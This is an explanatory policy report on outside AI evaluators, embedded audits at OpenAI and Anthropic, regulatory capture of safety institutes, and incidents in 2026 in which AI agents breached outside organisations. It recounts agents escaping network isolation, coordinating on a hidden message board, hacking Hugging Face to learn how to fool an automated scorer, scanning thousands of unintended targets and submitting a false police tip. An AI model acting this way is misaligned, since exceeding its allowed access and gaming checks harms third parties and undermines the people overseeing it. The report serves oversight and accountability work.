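| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
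| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful questions, and some concern models in training or internal use, which institutes seldom see. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to have METR test its monitors again. But the access is narrower than Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

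The terms limit whom assessors can talk to and what they can do with the answers. Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can suggest names, but it may talk freely only to employees on a list that OpenAI approves. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule might well discourage employees from raising complaints about the company's safety work.

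Before Apollo can publish something it learned even in an approved conversation, it must either establish the point independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also lets the company block a true statement that only its staff can support. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

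Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about any such model. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access and redactions.

OpenAI may not demand that Apollo redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI told the public broadcaster NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but argued that it did not meet Altman's pledge. The terms support his argument, although a successful pilot could still lead to more, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

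A dispute in October may have made OpenAI's staff more cautious about talking to outsiders. The company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and auditors depend on staff being willing to talk to them.

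### How evaluators get their money

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its review of the company's research, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Anthropic did give METR free tokens, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and a temporary workspace. Such help in kind is worth less to an evaluator than a fee, because most of it goes into the evaluation itself. But organisations that refuse fees depend on donations, which limit how fast their work can grow.

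Other evaluators are businesses. Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking skills for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors. Investors can fund staff and equipment long before customers do, but they eventually expect a return, and only a few companies have frontier models to test. Losing one of those companies as a customer would hurt an evaluator far more than losing one client would hurt an accounting firm with thousands.

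Goodfire's role is a further complication because OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before it became one of the four assessors. Goodfire turned the idea down, which Mowshowitz took as a good sign about its motives, although he thought its assignment looked much like contract work.

Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, raises the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

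Enron is a well-known warning from financial auditing. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress banned auditors of listed companies from selling their clients many kinds of consulting, a restriction the accord does not include.

### Speed, and the power to dismiss

The main argument for relying on private auditors is that they can start quickly. METR's team was working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's essay. The European Commission waited a year for its enforcement powers, and the American testing centre's budget has not grown with its work. A developer can pay for more auditors without waiting for a legislature, and can offer them access that it has refused to give governments. The National Law Review adds that a general duty to have working controls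 and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules.

Private auditors haven't yet shown that they can work at the scale required. METR's review of one question at one company took about six person-months, and METR is now due to do two assessments at OpenAI as well. To prevent leaks of trade secrets, the companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, but this would worsen the shortage of experts. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model.

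Even if auditors had more money, AI companies would still choose who audits them. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. After Gyges wrote, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. His point about authority still stands, because Anthropic did not have to give METR access and can decline to renew the arrangement.

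Companies also pay their own financial auditors, so payment alone does not make an audit worthless, but the law offsets the conflict of interest with other safeguards. At a company listed in the United States, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, a public board inspects the auditor's work, and the company must disclose a change of auditor and certain disagreements that preceded it. By contrast, a frontier developer under the accord could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one and describe the change as routine. A developer could voluntarily adopt some of the protections for financial audits, for example by letting its board committee appoint the evaluator for a fixed term. Alternatively, a regulator or a federally funded research centre could choose the evaluator.

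### Audits in state law

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315, which Anthropic supported, requires developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. However, an annual audit may come too late for a model that a company trains, uses internally and replaces within a few months.

California has focused on the auditors. In autumn 2026 it adopted laws that create a process for validating them, according to Crowell & Moring. AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help the public find out who the auditors are, but it does not by itself require developers to hire one. The two states' approaches would work better together, because one law would create demand for audits and the other would set conditions for auditors.

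In its original 2025 form, SB 813, another California bill, would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm, and so a reason to seek review without being forced to. Developers could also have looked for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would have depended heavily on the attorney general's willingness to withdraw approval from lenient certifiers.

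In June 2026, Amodei called for a stronger system than any of these, as The Decoder reported. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would have to test models for risks from cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. An evaluator's bad result would go to that agency, whereas under the accord it goes to a committee of the company's own board.

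## Who found and investigated the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta repeatedly went beyond what their training runs and tests allowed, and some got into other organisations' computers. The four developers disclosed roughly 30 such cases between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The developers found most of the well-documented cases, often months afterwards, and the victims found a few. UK AISI, which had an incident in its own tests, seems to be the only government body to have found one first.

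### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use software flaws.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently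 linked to tests of hacking skill.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI took the store offline and fixed some weaknesses, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Its incident response leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI conceded that some could have triggered an earlier response.

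OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face break-in almost by accident. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside its own network led its staff to a set of Hugging Face credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials cancelled, they learned that it had already cancelled some of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted this exchange from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

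Hugging Face learned the likely source of the attack a week after ending it. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, told the public on 21 July, and stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible on 25 July. EU officials say OpenAI told the European Commission before it told the public.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate. OpenAI's 37-page account and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune (2026).

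METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the second report. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed.

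The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, or whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. The outsiders therefore could not assess the decision an overseer would most want to check, which was to let the June run continue. OpenAI's account is the main public evidence of that decision. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims.

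Within those limits, the investigators had deep access, which grew as the work went on. For the first two visits, they had about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had selected using search terms. They complained that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, some of which they already had. The transcripts included the agents' unedited written reasoning. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript that had produced each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

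METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents attacked to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

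The investigators had too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private version had more than 100 such quotations. METR wrote that OpenAI had made no other cuts that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report said so.

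METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. METR stood by its conclusions, and there is no sign that they were wrong. But an investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

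The August report does not trace the misbehaviour back to particular training runs or judge whether the planned fixes dealt with the cause. METR had said in July that a full investigation should do both, and that it could take weeks or months (The Decoder summarised the proposal).

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure appears to have prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

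One breach reached a security company that automatically installs new software packages to check them for malware. In another, a research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's application. At one point in its run, the model noted that the account it had entered had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped the attack there, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

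Anthropic blamed a mistake in the test set-up. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had escaped from a network that OpenAI meant to isolate. This difference matters for judging the models, although both companies' models broke into other organisations.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic notified the parties affected by the fourth incident.

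The search was far larger than any outsider could have carried out, but Anthropic designed it and used its own model to judge the results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, announced plans for an independent review by METR. By then Anthropic had paused its external cyber evaluations.

### Tests by contractors and researchers

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the same contractor had built. According to TechRadar, the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor. When one company builds the test network and another supplies the model, each can assume that the other has blocked internet access.

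The Meta and Google cases happened in tests by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. Agents running on Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, and Google took about four months to confirm it. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed its agents had also reached a real outside organisation. It is unclear who first noticed either breach. A contractor may hold the network records while the developer holds the model's transcripts, in which case neither can establish what happened without the other.

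On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI noticed quickly and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it logged 487 messages and more than 36,000 requests to a decoy it had prepared. Trajectory Labs, a safety research company, had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The company says it did not directly instruct them to hack any website.

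*Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, AndreyEx's Russian account of the two organisations' reports, says that Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon but Epoch AI could not confirm this. A victim can see an attack as it happens but usually needs the operator's help to identify the model behind it.

### An Australian portal and a police website

In June an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays health benefits. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar counts 84 days between the breach and the notification, which dates the breach to about 18 June. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, and that Australia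 began its own forensic investigation.

A case in Philadelphia did less harm. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. Anthropic was having the model carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and the instructions did not forbid filling in forms. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached any detective, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and also informed the White House.

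Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic had ended the automated process and added a check to future tests. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's earlier search of 481 million transcripts had either not covered this test or not ranked the tip as serious.

In both cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew that anything had happened. In Philadelphia, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and 9 more to report it. In Australia, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access, depending on when in August it found out, and another 10 to 40 to tell the government. A legal deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident, as the EU's does, would shorten only the time between discovery and reporting.

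Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. TechRadar notes that many organisations keep their access logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Services Australia heard from OpenAI about a week before its logs would have been deleted. The companies in the Gemini case would have lost their logs before they heard, unless they had noticed the breach themselves.

### UK AISI's own runs

Between 25 and 28 July, agents that UK AISI was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The runs began four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that the agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Cross, an agent overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent.

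UK AISI had chosen to give the agents internet access and, according to Anthropic, tested Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards. Both choices had a purpose, since testers can learn little about how an agent would use the internet if it has no connection. But they put people at risk who had no part in the test, and UK AISI had no special protection against the failures that had occurred at the companies. A government that demands more testing also needs rules for its own testers, such as limits on live internet access and a duty to warn anyone the agents contact.

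UK AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the runs ended. Most developers took much longer to report their incidents. Like the companies, UK AISI investigated itself, and Anthropic also began analyzing what Mythos 5 had done.

### How many incidents were there?

The number of incidents depends heavily on who is counting. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents. Most will probably turn out to be minor or false alarms.

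California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had told state investigators it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The figure of more than 80 includes events that harmed nobody. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems, mostly without any public announcement, according to Inc. Russia. No court has tested the claims.

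The suit also covers an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training got around its network isolation. OpenAI had disclosed the incident by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India. The suit adds to that disclosure, alleging that OpenAI detected the incident within minutes but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

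Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order requiring the company to change its practices. The company replied that it had investigated the Hugging Face break-in thoroughly and that the suit singled out one company for a problem the whole industry faces.

| Incident in 2026 | Who noticed | When others knew | Who investigated | What followed |
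|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face learned the source on 20 July; the European Commission knew by 21 July | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Training pauses, EU requests and a lawsuit by California |
| OpenAI agent at Services Australia, June | OpenAI, in August | The government knew on 10 September, after 84 days | OpenAI and the Australian government | Forensic investigation |
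| OpenAI research model, 20 September | OpenAI, within minutes | The public knew by 25 September | OpenAI | An 11-day halt for its most capable models |
| Claude models at three organisations, from April | Anthropic, in July | The Commission knew before the public did on 30 July | Anthropic, with a METR review planned | Pause in external cyber tests, EU requests |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, in August | Affected parties heard after seven months or more | Anthropic | Search of 481 million transcripts |
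| Claude on a Philadelphia police website, 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | Police knew on 7 October, after 81 days; the White House also heard | Anthropic | End of the automated test process |
| Gemini agents at three companies, May | Unclear | Google confirmed it after about four months | Unclear | Disclosure |
| Meta agents at an outside organisation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Disclosure by Meta |
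| UK AISI's runs, 25–28 July | UK AISI | The public knew on 4 August, after a week | UK AISI and Anthropic | Public incident report |
| Trajectory Labs' agents at Epoch AI, 20 October | Epoch AI | Epoch AI knew during the runs; the public knew by 16 November | Both organisations | Published accounts |

### The October practices

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Members of a NIST industry consortium commented on the practices before publication (ExecutiveGov).

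The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit rules or security measures. The relevant rules are those that limit the agent's task or keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The National Law Review explains that the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident but the source of a control incident. The Hugging Face break-in was both kinds of incident.

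"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If an agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in a webpage, that is not a control incident under this definition. Some of Anthropic's cases are hard to classify. Anthropic had told Claude to attack a target, and Claude attacked a real system that it mistook for part of the exercise, so a developer could argue that the agent had followed its instructions. That argument is weaker for the research model that scanned 9,000 other targets after failing to reach its own.

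The practices distinguish between four kinds of recipient for reports.

| Recipient | What the company should report | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Affected parties, including those whose systems were only a stepping stone | Notice of the incident, with timelines and transcripts for their responders | Voluntary under the practices |
| CISA and law enforcement | Cybersecurity incidents | Compulsory where a law requires it |
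| The US centre (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Control incidents and near-misses, including what the agents did without permission and why | Voluntary |
| The public | Details, where appropriate | Voluntary |

The request for explanations is valuable because a standard breach report would describe the damage to a server but not why an agent attacked it. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want companies to inform the public "as early as feasible". That wording is looser than a fixed number of days, and a company could use it to justify a delay as long as OpenAI's in Australia.

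Several of the practices respond to failures from the summer. The agencies advise companies to stop affected runs automatically and to restart agents only after checking that the new controls would have caught the incident. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days after the July outage, and its agents had internet access again a day later. The agencies also recommend that people verify key facts and that AI models from a different family check the analysis. Neither METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's use of Claude would have met the second recommendation.

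A TechRadar article objected that the practices are written for the companies that run AI agents, while none of the organisations harmed in these incidents was training or testing one. The agencies do tell developers to notify victims, but a hospital or small software company that finds a strange login gets little help in recognising an AI agent or finding its operator.

Courts may eventually give the practices more force. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which would matter in cases like California's. Until then, neither the US centre nor the NSA can use them to demand a report or open an investigation. NIST plans further work with a group of outside organisations and is considering separate guidance on harm from misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That guidance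 could cover cases where an agent follows a criminal's hidden instructions, which the October definition leaves out.

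## Can the institutes stay independent of the industry and of politicians?

Safety institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models and on governments for their money and mandate, and an institute can resist pressure from one while giving in to the other. A developer could use its control over access to get gentler tests or less critical reports. A politician could use control over the institute's money or mandate to suppress a finding or redirect the work.

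### What would prove capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry steers the public body overseeing it toward the industry's interests and away from the public's. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his 1971 article never used the phrase. That article, *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry usually prefers rules that keep newcomers out, hold back rival products or fix prices, because newcomers would share any subsidy it got from the state.

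Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks. They were also looser in states with many farm trucks and in states with good roads. The first two patterns suggest that railways and farmers got what they wanted. But a state with good roads had a sound public reason to allow heavy trucks, so the data fit a mixture of lobbying and sensible policy. A ProMarket essay published fifty years after Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

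Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute
2. show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
3. show that the industry deliberately sought the move, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

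Showing that an industry had a motive to influence its regulator, or benefited from the regulator's decisions, is not enough to prove capture. Writers have often cited an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, predicted that the new federal railway commission would come to see things as the railways did. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter is a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome, not a record of what the commission did.

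They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a public body less valuable, but the public is still better off with the body than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. Capture can also be "corrosive", meaning that companies weaken oversight rather than use it against competitors. Corrosive capture is the more likely danger for a safety institute, because most institutes don't issue licenses and so cannot keep new companies out of the market.

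Suppose an institute writes in a draft report that a model's safeguards fail, but writes in the published version that they could be better. To prove capture, a critic would have to produce both versions, show that the developer had pressed for the change, perhaps by hinting that it might not share its next model, and explain why the blunter version served the public. If the institute had only removed instructions for a working attack, the change would benefit both the developer and the public.

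Carpenter and Moss's standard misses one likely case, in which staff soften a draft without being asked because they want to see the next model. METR admitted something similar after investigating the Hugging Face break-in, writing that worry about future invitations had affected some of its editing. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some capture, but they think false alarms are far more common.

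### Studies of influence on AI policy

The best-known study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, early 2024), draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly in the United States. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models.

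| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing what officials know | 9 |
| The status of company experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about the companies' influence. Most feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed the danger Stigler emphasised, that established companies would use regulation against competitors. The experts also named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve, which shows how hard it is to meet the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

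These are informed opinions from a small sample, and they describe the period before the US institute signed its first testing agreements. No interviewee thought that companies were then trying to reshape the institutions of oversight, but OpenAI proposed doing so a year later.

In a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common involved shaping public debate, and breaking or contesting existing laws. The researchers call the problem an emergency, but say that their study does not measure how far capture occurs. Their list is wider than Carpenter and Moss's definition, because a company that violates copyright law has not necessarily changed what any public body does. Newspapers would also rarely learn of quiet pressure on a safety institute.

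### Access, staff and computing power

A developer can put pressure on an institute most directly by withholding a model. Anthropic showed that developers can do this at will when it refused to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Rost notes that no British rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public about such a refusal. The public learned of this one from a newspaper, so there may have been others that nobody reported.

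It is harder to show that companies withhold models as punishment. UK AISI publicly described weaknesses in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic refused access to Mythos 5.1 in September, but no public evidence connects the two events, and Anthropic may have had other reasons. UK AISI also published an unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra in September, but it evidently kept its access to OpenAI's models, because its December results included a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

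*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that private evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few valuable companies, which exposes evaluators to capture. Institutes share this weakness, but because they are publicly funded, they would lose access, not income, if they lost a developer's goodwill.

Staff have moved in both directions between the institutes and AI developers. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025. None of these moves shows that anyone changed a finding. An institute that refused to hire from the industry would have few candidates who had worked on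 a frontier model. Departures pose a greater risk than hires, because testers who hope for a job at a developer have a reason not to offend it. A waiting period before staff could join a developer would reduce this risk but make recruitment harder.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024. One compared the AI industry to the young nuclear industry of the 1950s and thought they were especially likely because few credible leaders on AI policy were independent of AI companies.

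Institutes can also come to depend on developers for computing power. Anthropic promised the US government computing power when it got Fable 5 back on the market. The company was under heavy pressure at the time, so the offer is poor evidence that it was buying influence. Still, such help would be difficult to give up once a testing programme relied on it. Bollinger and colleagues consider lasting funding from outside the industry the most effective structural step toward independent monitoring. Public money can buy an institute its own computers, but these help mainly with open-weight models, because closed models normally run on machines that the developer controls.

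### Information and publication

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it. In AI, those people often work for the companies, which can affect policy even if nobody behaves corruptly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about a central AI regulator while arguing for private alternatives. It adds that groups whose incomes AI may threaten, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, could also capture the regulator and make the rules too strict.

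Running their own tests gives the institutes some protection from industry influence. UK AISI could itself count how often Astra attacked targets outside its task, without needing OpenAI's opinion. The institutes depend more on companies for facts that tests can't reveal, such as how a developer trained a model or uses it internally.

Agreements about publication could give a company influence that outsiders would never notice. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by some private evaluators. The terms of the US centre's 2026 agreements are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has accepted a similar condition. The centre could settle the question by publishing its agreements with trade secrets removed.

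### OpenAI and the US centre's mandate

Lobbying over the US centre's mandate is the best-documented of these channels. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the government "reimagine" the US AI Safety Institute as a single "front door" for companies dealing with federal agencies (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*). Three months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and made it the industry's main point of contact in government. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) argues that this abandoned the institute's aim of working with academics and civil society as well as companies.

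This resembles capture, because a company asked for a change and got something close to it, but the second and third parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard are still in doubt. FedScoop judged in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the body's main role stayed more or less the same, so the shift in policy may have been small. Lutnick also had his own reasons for the change, since he had complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The narrowing had already begun under President Biden. Oduro recalls asking in November 2023 for civil society's concerns to inform all of the institute's planned working groups. The organisers did not do this, and the proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security.

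Carvão and colleagues also analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI plans. Close to 94 per cent of civil society respondents put the public interest, responsible AI and safety first, while a minority, 41 per cent, of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer limits. People who write to the government are not a representative sample of the public.

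Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for a stronger centre in June 2026, a week before news broke that officials had stopped the centre's public reports. By August OpenAI had also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. These requests seem at first to count against the capture thesis, because a company that wanted weak oversight would be unlikely to ask for a better-funded tester.

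But OpenAI had several interests in the request. The June executive order gave the NSA a large part in assessing models, and analysts thought security officials might slow releases. By contrast, OpenAI had worked with the centre since 2024. The "front door" was also partly meant to spare companies from following different rules in each state, and a respected federal tester would strengthen the argument for that. The centre's tests are useful to OpenAI too. For example, the centre's staff found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent and let the company fix the flaw quietly.

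None of this makes the request harmful. A larger budget for testers probably benefits both the public and OpenAI, and Carpenter and Moss do not count a shared benefit as capture. A better test of a company's motives is whether it would also accept a centre that could test its models and publish the results, both without its consent.

### Findings that companies did not want

The institutes' publications are the strongest evidence against industry capture. UK AISI reported that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, and that Astra had attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. It published the second finding while OpenAI was selling the model. A developer with real control over the institute would have stopped or delayed that report.

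These findings make strong capture of UK AISI implausible, but they don't rule out a weaker form. Readers can't see which reports an institute dropped or softened. A developer could also easily tolerate criticism that never delays a product, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described postponing a release because of an institute's findings. That may only reflect the institutes' lack of legal power, so the public record can look similar whether an institute is mildly captured or is honest but has no authority.

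### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, is a well-documented example of a public body that relied too heavily on a company. For decades it had let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

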